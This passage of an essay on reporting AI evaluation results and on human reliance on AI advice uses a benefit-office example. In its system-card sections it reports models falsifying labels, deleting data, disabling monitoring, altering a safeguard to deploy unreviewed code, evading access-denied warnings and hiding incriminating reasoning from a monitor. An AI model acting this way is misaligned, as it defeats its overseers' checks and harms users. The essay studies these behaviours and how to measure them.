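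This result is consistent with the speed-dating experiment, where stated accuracy rates of 60% and 70% also had little effect. A stated rate may need to be high before it changes people's behaviour, and even then the change can be small. According to He and colleagues, participants in that experiment agreed with the model in about 75% of their final answers when given no accuracy rate, and in about 80% when told it was 90% or 95% accurate.

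Some participants said the analogies were unhelpful because they knew nothing about French trains, and one who distrusted weather forecasts distrusted the system for the same reason. He et al. suggest that the analogies may also have drawn attention to the risk that the system was wrong. They think participants relied on the system too little because participants overestimated their own skill, but leave this for later studies to test.

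The paper's figures imply that people accepted about 80% of the wrong recommendations and only about 65% of the right ones. This is largely because the cases were hard. In a pilot study without advice, people got only 43% of the cases right, so a recommendation that matched their own view was more likely than usual to be wrong. People whose own judgment is this unreliable can understand the system's accuracy rate perfectly and still be unable to tell good advice from bad.

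### Adding a signal to each case

A confidence signal that varies from case to case can help people tell correct decisions from errors, which a single overall accuracy rate can't do. Suppose model A marks 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and these include 240 of its 400 errors. The error rate is then 24% among the marked files and 1.8% among the rest. By concentrating on the marked files, a caseworker can look closely at 60% of the errors while spending most of their time on a tenth of the files. But the signal has to be reliable. The betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues showed how much harm confident errors can do, and model B's confidence scores might be just as high for its rural refusals as for its other decisions.

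In the later trial, 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, work with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contains errors in three of six cases, the same proportion that Qazi and colleagues used for their flawed advice. The nudge combines a baseline figure for the model's accuracy with a confidence signal for each case, so the trial can measure only their joint effect. A doctor who rejects more wrong advice might have become warier of all advice after reading the baseline figure, or might have checked the low-confidence cases more carefully. To separate these explanations, researchers would need one group that sees only the figure and another that sees only the signals.

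The effect of a warning also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a warning makes doctors reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong advice and 10 points more of the right advice, and that every rejection of wrong advice leads to the right diagnosis. If half the advice is wrong, doctors gain ten correct diagnoses per 100 cases and lose five. If 4% is wrong, they gain fewer than one and lose almost ten. A warning can therefore look very good in a trial with many planted errors but do harm in ordinary use. If trials reported results separately for right and wrong advice, a hospital could work out the effect at its own error rate.

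### Letting people adjust the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) ran four studies of how being able to adjust a model's forecasts affects people's willingness to use it. In the first, 288 people forecast high school students' percentiles on a maths test. They knew the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

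The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a later study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust them by only 2. The forecasts were typically off by 17.5 percentiles, so a change of 2 could do little to improve them. People therefore seem to value having some control more than the corrections it allows.

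The fourth study tested whether people keep this willingness after learning that the model makes errors. In it, 818 people made ten forecasts with the model and then learned how large the average error had been. Those who had been unable to change the forecasts became less satisfied and less confident, while those who could adjust them showed no significant drop in either. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of the people who had previously been able to make changes chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of the others. This is direct evidence that giving people a little control can weaken their reaction to a model's errors.

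In the second round, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as those who left them alone (18.2). People who relied on their own forecasts had an average error of 24.5. The benefit came from using the model at all, not from learning which forecasts to correct, and adjustments often made the forecasts worse. Letting people adjust a model therefore mostly makes them rely on it more. If the office let caseworkers change model B's income estimates by up to 2%, they might accept the model more readily, but they couldn't fix an estimate that was a third too low for a seasonal worker.

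Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the comparison with 280 people who predicted bicycle rentals. When participants could adjust the model, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% when they could not. Some participants also saw graphs of how the model used each piece of information, such as temperature and time of day. The graphs made no significant difference, with 63.9% choosing the model after seeing them and 60.2% without them.

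Participants who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect that small reliably. The graphs described the model in general, so they did little to help people decide whether a particular prediction was wrong.

Sixty-eight participants predicted rentals more accurately than the model, and 67 of them could see its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues think this suggests that some people corrected its mistakes. But anyone who changes a model's predictions slightly has a fair chance of beating it by luck, so the same people would have to beat it again on new cases to show skill.

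Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who received a remedy was less averse than about 59% of those who didn't. Changes to the setting where people use the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues consider it promising to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful. That might keep a manager from dropping a good model too soon, but it gives a caseworker no more reason to accept a correct refusal than a wrong one. Because these studies measured aversion, a positive effect doesn't show that people got better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

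### Asking people to correct mistakes

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, found that correcting a system's clear errors can make people trust it less. Letting caseworkers help to improve a system may therefore not increase their trust in it. In the paper's first experiment, 107 people checked 90 images in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. Some only said whether the system was right, while others also removed wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The system was 80% accurate in all three rounds, regardless of participants' feedback.

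People who corrected the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. Their estimates of its accuracy and their ratings of trust were not significantly lower, although the paper's abstract describes effects on both. Average accuracy estimates fell from the first round to the last in all groups. Whether participants believed the system was learning from their answers made no detectable difference.

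Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better after spending time correcting them. If so, the benefit office's most careful reviewers would remember the most mistakes and might end up with the lowest opinion of the model, even if it hadn't changed. A monthly count of errors in a random sample could help them tell whether the model was getting worse.

The pattern was different when the feedback was more a matter of opinion. In a text-sorting task, some people chose which words best revealed a passage's subject. Giving this feedback had no detectable effect on their trust, and participants generally thought the system improved over time, although its accuracy stayed the same. Both results concern people's impressions of a system, so they don't show whether giving feedback makes anyone better at accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

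### Matching the help to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, provide better evidence about whether people can tell right advice from wrong, because they measured reliance on each separately. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some were doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms, and others were members of the public answering science questions.

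The doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high (26%, compared with 8% when it was lower) and rejected more right ones when their trust was low (68%, compared with 40% otherwise). Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI add reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8.

They tested the full method with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two groups of 30 people answering science questions. These results cover cases in which the person and the model first disagreed:

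| Measure | Ordinary help | Help matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Both error rates added together, at low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final answers correct, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

A general shift towards more or less trust could produce either of the first two changes, so the third row is more informative. Subtracting each total in that row from 100 gives the share of right advice people accepted minus the share of wrong advice they accepted. This difference was 16.5 points with ordinary help and 31.8 points with matched help, so people were better at telling right advice from wrong with matched help.

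The groups were small, and the comparison includes only moments when trust was low or high. The extra help could have changed who reached those moments, so the two columns may cover somewhat different people.

In the experiments with a simulated AI, showing the same explanations all the time worked less well and sometimes made decisions worse. This may help explain why explanations were useful here, whereas Claude Sonnet's reasons often misled people in the study by Shi and colleagues. Participants here had already given their own answer, and they saw reasons for the AI's answer only when they distrusted it.

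A forced 10-second pause before the final answer also helped when trust was high. People accepted less wrong advice and were more accurate. When trust was low, a message claiming that the AI was "thinking" did not have these benefits.

The benefit office would find the full method hard to copy. Participants reported their trust after every problem and immediately learned the right answer, which caseworkers rarely do. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from the record of each person's work with the AI, but their estimates were poor at identifying moments of low or high trust. A system that gives people reasons to trust it when they doubt it could also become manipulative, and Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that it is tracking their trust.

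### Judging before seeing the answer

Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make their own predictions before they use a model, so that they can find out how good they are at the task. Participants in the speed-dating, loan and trust experiments all answered before they saw the AI's advice, so those experiments don't test whether answering first helps. In the heart-sound study, half the participants judged first, but this didn't help them resist a failing system. For the suggestion to work, people also need to learn their own scores, because someone who judges first but never finds out how often they were right may stay overconfident.

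Even if recording a first judgement doesn't improve the final decision, it can help the office measure how caseworkers rely on model A. Suppose caseworkers wrote down their own decision on a random sample of files before seeing the model's, and experts later settled the right answers. The office could then count how often caseworkers gave up a correct decision for a wrong recommendation, and how often they kept a wrong decision when the model was right. It could repeat the count after introducing an accuracy figure, a confidence signal or a pause, to see whether both numbers had fallen or one had fallen while the other rose.

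## What should an evaluation report show?

The format below combines error rates with examples of errors. Each of its seven elements is meant to counter a mistake that people made in earlier experiments:

| Element | Mistake it guards against | Evidence that it helps readers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 10,000 cases | Forgetting the cases that went right | Tested on doctors and the public with medical risks, with mixed results |
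| A baseline, such as staff or the current system | Comparing AI with perfection | Indirect: people followed a model more after seeing its score beside their own |
| Errors by severity and frequency | Letting one absurd error, or one average, stand for everything | Similar tables about medicines improved people's choices |
| Results by subgroup | Missing a diffuse error | Inferred from arithmetic |
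| Random examples, separate from the worst ones | Judging by the strangest case | Mostly inferred |
| Uncertainty intervals | Mistaking luck for a real difference | Tested mainly for their effect on trust in the figures |
| How often reviewers reject wrong outputs, and right ones | Assuming that human review removes errors | Inferred |

### Counts instead of percentages alone

Suppose a manager wants to know how often caseworkers are right when they reject one of model A's decisions. The model is wrong 4% of the time, and caseworkers reject 25% of its wrong decisions and 1% of its right ones. Few people can work out the answer from those percentages, but it is easier with counts. Of 10,000 decisions, 400 are wrong and caseworkers reject 100 of them. The other 9,600 are right and caseworkers reject 96 of them. So caseworkers are right in 100 of 196 rejections, or about half.

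Psychologists call such counts *natural frequencies*, because they divide a single group of cases the way someone keeping a tally would. In 1998, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors similar questions about medical tests. The doctors answered correctly 10% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found lower success rates, about 4% and 24%, so most people got the answer wrong even with natural frequencies.

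Counts such as "2 in 1,000" seem to help most when a reader has to combine several rates. For a single rate, percentages may be slightly better. In a 2011 trial with almost 3,000 adults, Woloshin and Schwartz found that people understood a medicine's benefits and harms a little better from percentages than from counts. A report can easily give both counts and percentages.

Counts can also mislead when they are out of different totals. In a 1997 study by Yamagishi, people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 people in 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 in 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. A hurried reader could make a similar mistake with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one test by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100, equivalent to 3,600 in 10,000. OpenAI also gives the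 percentages, which make the gap clear.

An *icon array* shows the same information as a grid with one symbol per case and the errors in a different colour. In 2005, Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel asked people to imagine choosing between two heart treatments. Stories about individual patients swayed their choices less when they also saw the success rates as icon arrays. A grid of 10,000 squares with 400 coloured in, two of them red, might also reduce the influence of the story of the "dead" applicants.

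### Results for each case, and a fair baseline

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued that evaluation reports should break down average scores. One of their examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Burnell and colleagues also asked researchers to publish the result for every test case, and cited an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

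A subgroup table covers only the groups that its author thought of. If the report also includes results for each case, a reader who suspects that model B's errors come from seasonal work rather than rural addresses can regroup them and check. But anyone who tries enough groupings will find a gap by chance. If a system treats 20 groups equally and an analyst tests each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible.

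Full publication has drawbacks too. The benefit office can't publish applicants' files, and developers may train later models on public test questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, proposes withholding part of each test set for that reason. An independent auditor could still receive the results for every case.

Case-level results also make a baseline more informative. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that outperformed six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed several cancers that all six had detected. A reader who saw only the averages might conclude that the AI should replace the radiologists, while the individual cases suggest that patients would be safer with both.

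The human baseline needs as much care as the AI's result. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that human baselines be statistically robust. If the office compared 10,000 AI decisions with 50 human ones, most of the uncertainty would come from the small human sample. The network also recommends checking automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample, because a biased grader would distort every row of a report.

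This guidance mainly helps people who run evaluations. The network's document leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft guide that does cover analysing and reporting results, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's primary audience as technical staff.

### Uncertainty intervals

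Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that researchers should apply ordinary statistics to tests of language models and report how precise the results are. ISED now proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87% may therefore be no better.

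NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a 2026 publication on statistical models, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that need different uncertainty intervals. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the exact questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider set of questions that the test represents. Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different selection of questions would have produced a different score. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when it is unclear whether they differ on the wider set.

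Similarly, the two mistakes about "dead" applicants may be an exact count for May, but they are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 a month.

In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that a numerical range made people see a figure as less certain but reduced their trust in it only slightly. This may reassure organisations that worry intervals will make readers distrust the whole report.

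### A report on models A and B

Suppose both models decide all of one month's 10,000 applications on paper. Experts then fully re-examine 800 random rural files and 800 random other files, and caseworkers decide the same 1,600 files without AI. In a separate test, caseworkers review 200 wrong and 1,000 right decisions from each model. The numbers are imaginary, like the earlier ones, and the report might look like this:

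*Errors per 10,000 applications, with 95% intervals*

| | Model A | Model B | Caseworkers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 400 (290–510) | 600 (480–720) | 800 (640–960) |
| Wrong refusals | 250 (160–340) | 450 (350–550) | 500 (380–620) |
| Wrong refusals of living applicants as dead | 2 (0–7) | 0 (0–4) | Not measured |
| Wrong approvals | 150 (80–220) | 150 (80–220) | 300 (200–400) |
| Errors per 10,000 rural applications | 400 (260–540) | 1,500 (1,250–1,750) | 800 (610–990) |
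| Errors per 10,000 other applications | 400 (260–540) | 375 (240–510) | 800 (610–990) |
| Wrong decisions that reviewers reject | 25% (19–31%) | 15% (10–20%) | – |
| Right decisions that reviewers reject | 1% (0.4–1.6%) | 1% (0.4–1.6%) | – |

- *Difference between the models:* B makes 200 more errors per 10,000 than A (40–360).
- *Three random errors by model A:* it counted a one-off bonus as regular pay, approved someone with too much in savings, and used an out-of-date rent figure.
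- *Three random errors by model B:* it treated a fruit picker's summer wages as year-round income, did the same to a ski instructor, and missed a second job.
- *Worst errors from a targeted search:* model A refused two living applicants as dead. Auditors checked all 40 of its refusals on this ground and all 38 of model B's.

For all errors, the interval for the difference between the models doesn't include zero, although their separate intervals overlap slightly. Two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is fairly clear, so a report that compares systems should also give an interval for the difference. Without it, readers might take the overlap to mean that the models could be equally good.

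Model B makes fewer errors overall than the caseworkers, so a manager who read only the first row might choose it. Rural applicants would then face almost twice as many errors as they do now.

Based on the last two rows, human review would barely change the number of errors if reviewers reversed every decision they rejected. They would correct 100 of model A's errors but introduce 96 new ones, and correct 90 of model B's but introduce 94.

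The random examples can't replace the counts. Half of model B's errors affect rural applicants, so a random sample of three errors would include no rural applicants one time in eight. But the examples can show a reader what an ordinary error looks like, and two errors about seasonal wages might prompt someone to look for more.

### From a rate to a number of failures

A reader also needs to know how many failures to expect once a system is in use:

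expected failures = failure rate × number of uses

If 100 offices of the same size used Model A, its two "dead" applicants per 10,000 would become 200 a month. A test can miss very rare failures that would appear in wide use. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million would find none about 90% of the time, but a billion conversations would include about 100.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that gets a safe answer today may have a small chance, p, of getting a harmful one. If people send n prompts once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

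1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Researchers can estimate the probability that a prompt produces a harmful response by running the prompt many times. For one specific harmful text, they can calculate the probability from those the model assigns to each piece of the text. Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these highest values rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows.

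Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The worst 1 in 100 prompts each have a failure chance of at least 1 in 10,000, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 1,000. The natural logarithms of those chances are −9.2 and −6.9, so a tenfold increase in prompts moved the logarithm a quarter of the way to zero. If this pattern continues, the logarithm will be −5.2 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and −3.9 for the worst of 100,000, which is a failure chance of about 2%. A developer who had run each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no failures.

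Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in a test. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but not to promise a particular number of failures. The method also assumes that people will send the same kinds of prompts as the test.

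For more common failures, a developer can replay real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. They used an automated grader to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

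The replay correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 comparisons where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's tests on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave were right in 7 of the 13, about as often as a coin toss. But for GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error was for how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They think the main cause was that the simulation didn't match the real system closely enough. Readers can judge a developer's next forecast much better if they know how far off the last one was.

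### What developers report now

A single published score is often hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

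Developers publish more detail in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for Astra already follows much of the format. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with Sol, and an automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 includes deleting data without asking and disabling monitoring systems. Per 10,000 tasks, the results were:

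| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1,946 | 1,362 |
| 3 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour in these tasks, and reports that flags fell overall but rose for searches for passwords and other credentials. It also warns repeatedly that error rates on deliberately difficult tests don't represent ordinary use. Williams and colleagues' results are a good reason to take that warning seriously.

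The card gives 95% intervals for some tests, but the text comparing severity-3 flags gives only the counts, 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI describes this as 53% fewer, but if the flags are independent, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 69%. There were no severity-4 flags, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

OpenAI also describes four of Astra's severity-3 cases, including one where the model changed a safeguard so it could deploy unreviewed code. OpenAI calls these cases illustrative but doesn't explain how it chose them. Cases of severity 1 or 2 are about 200 times as common, and a few picked at random would give readers a better idea of Astra's usual faults.

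The most important missing figure may be the monitor's catch rate for each model. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. As an invented example, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severity-3 actions but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 85, and most of the improvement would disappear. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would be obvious even without the reasoning, but a reader can't rule out a smaller effect without knowing both catch rates.

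Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model with two levels of safeguards, so readers need to check which version a result describes. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, or fewer than 1 in 10,000. At a rate just under that limit, a billion similar outputs would include almost 100,000 cases. With a count and an interval, readers could judge whether to expect close to that many or far fewer.

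### Objections to the format

Any severity scale contains value judgements. OpenAI's severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Someone who cares more about other people affected by the action might draw the line elsewhere. In the benefit office, applicants and taxpayers could reasonably disagree about whether a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong approval. Somebody still has to choose the categories for separate counts, but readers can then apply their own weights, which a single severity score would not allow.

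A weak baseline can also make a bad system look acceptable. Model A's 400 errors look good next to the caseworkers' 800, but it still wrongly refuses 250 people a month. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra tried to get around warnings such as "access denied" in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. That is much lower, but still almost one run in five, even if most of the situations were low-stakes. A baseline helps a manager choose between the available options. To decide whether any of them is acceptable, the office needs a limit that it set before seeing the results. If the limit were 500 errors per 10,000 for every group, model B would clearly fail. Model A would pass on its estimates, but its intervals reach 540, so the office would need a larger audit to be sure.

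Readers may also ignore the table. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical prediction system with a gallery of similar patients to help explain each prediction. The people who helped build the system loved the gallery, but wider audiences didn't use it. Marai and colleagues recommend showing a model's limits without making readers click on anything.

There is better evidence that a short table can help people choose. In a 2009 trial, Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch showed some people a one-page table of the benefits and side effects of two heartburn drugs. Of those who saw it, 68% said they would choose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual information from advertisements. The participants were members of the public choosing a medicine for themselves. A manager choosing an AI system for others may have different motives, such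 as avoiding bad press, and none of these trials tested that kind of decision.

One vivid example may still outweigh the rest of the report, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Marai and colleagues suggest galleries of failures to help people recognise systematic mistakes, but a gallery filled with the strangest cases would mislead readers as an incident log does. Putting the frequency in the same sentence as the example might help: "Model A refused a living applicant as dead, which happens about twice in 10,000 applications." The icon array experiment gives some reason for hope, but it concerned patients' stories, not AI errors.

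The office could test this itself by giving half its managers the full report and the other half a version without the description of the worst errors, then asking both groups which model they would choose. The table already includes the two "dead" applicants, so both groups would have the same facts about them. If many more of the managers who read the description chose model B, the description's vividness would be the likely reason.
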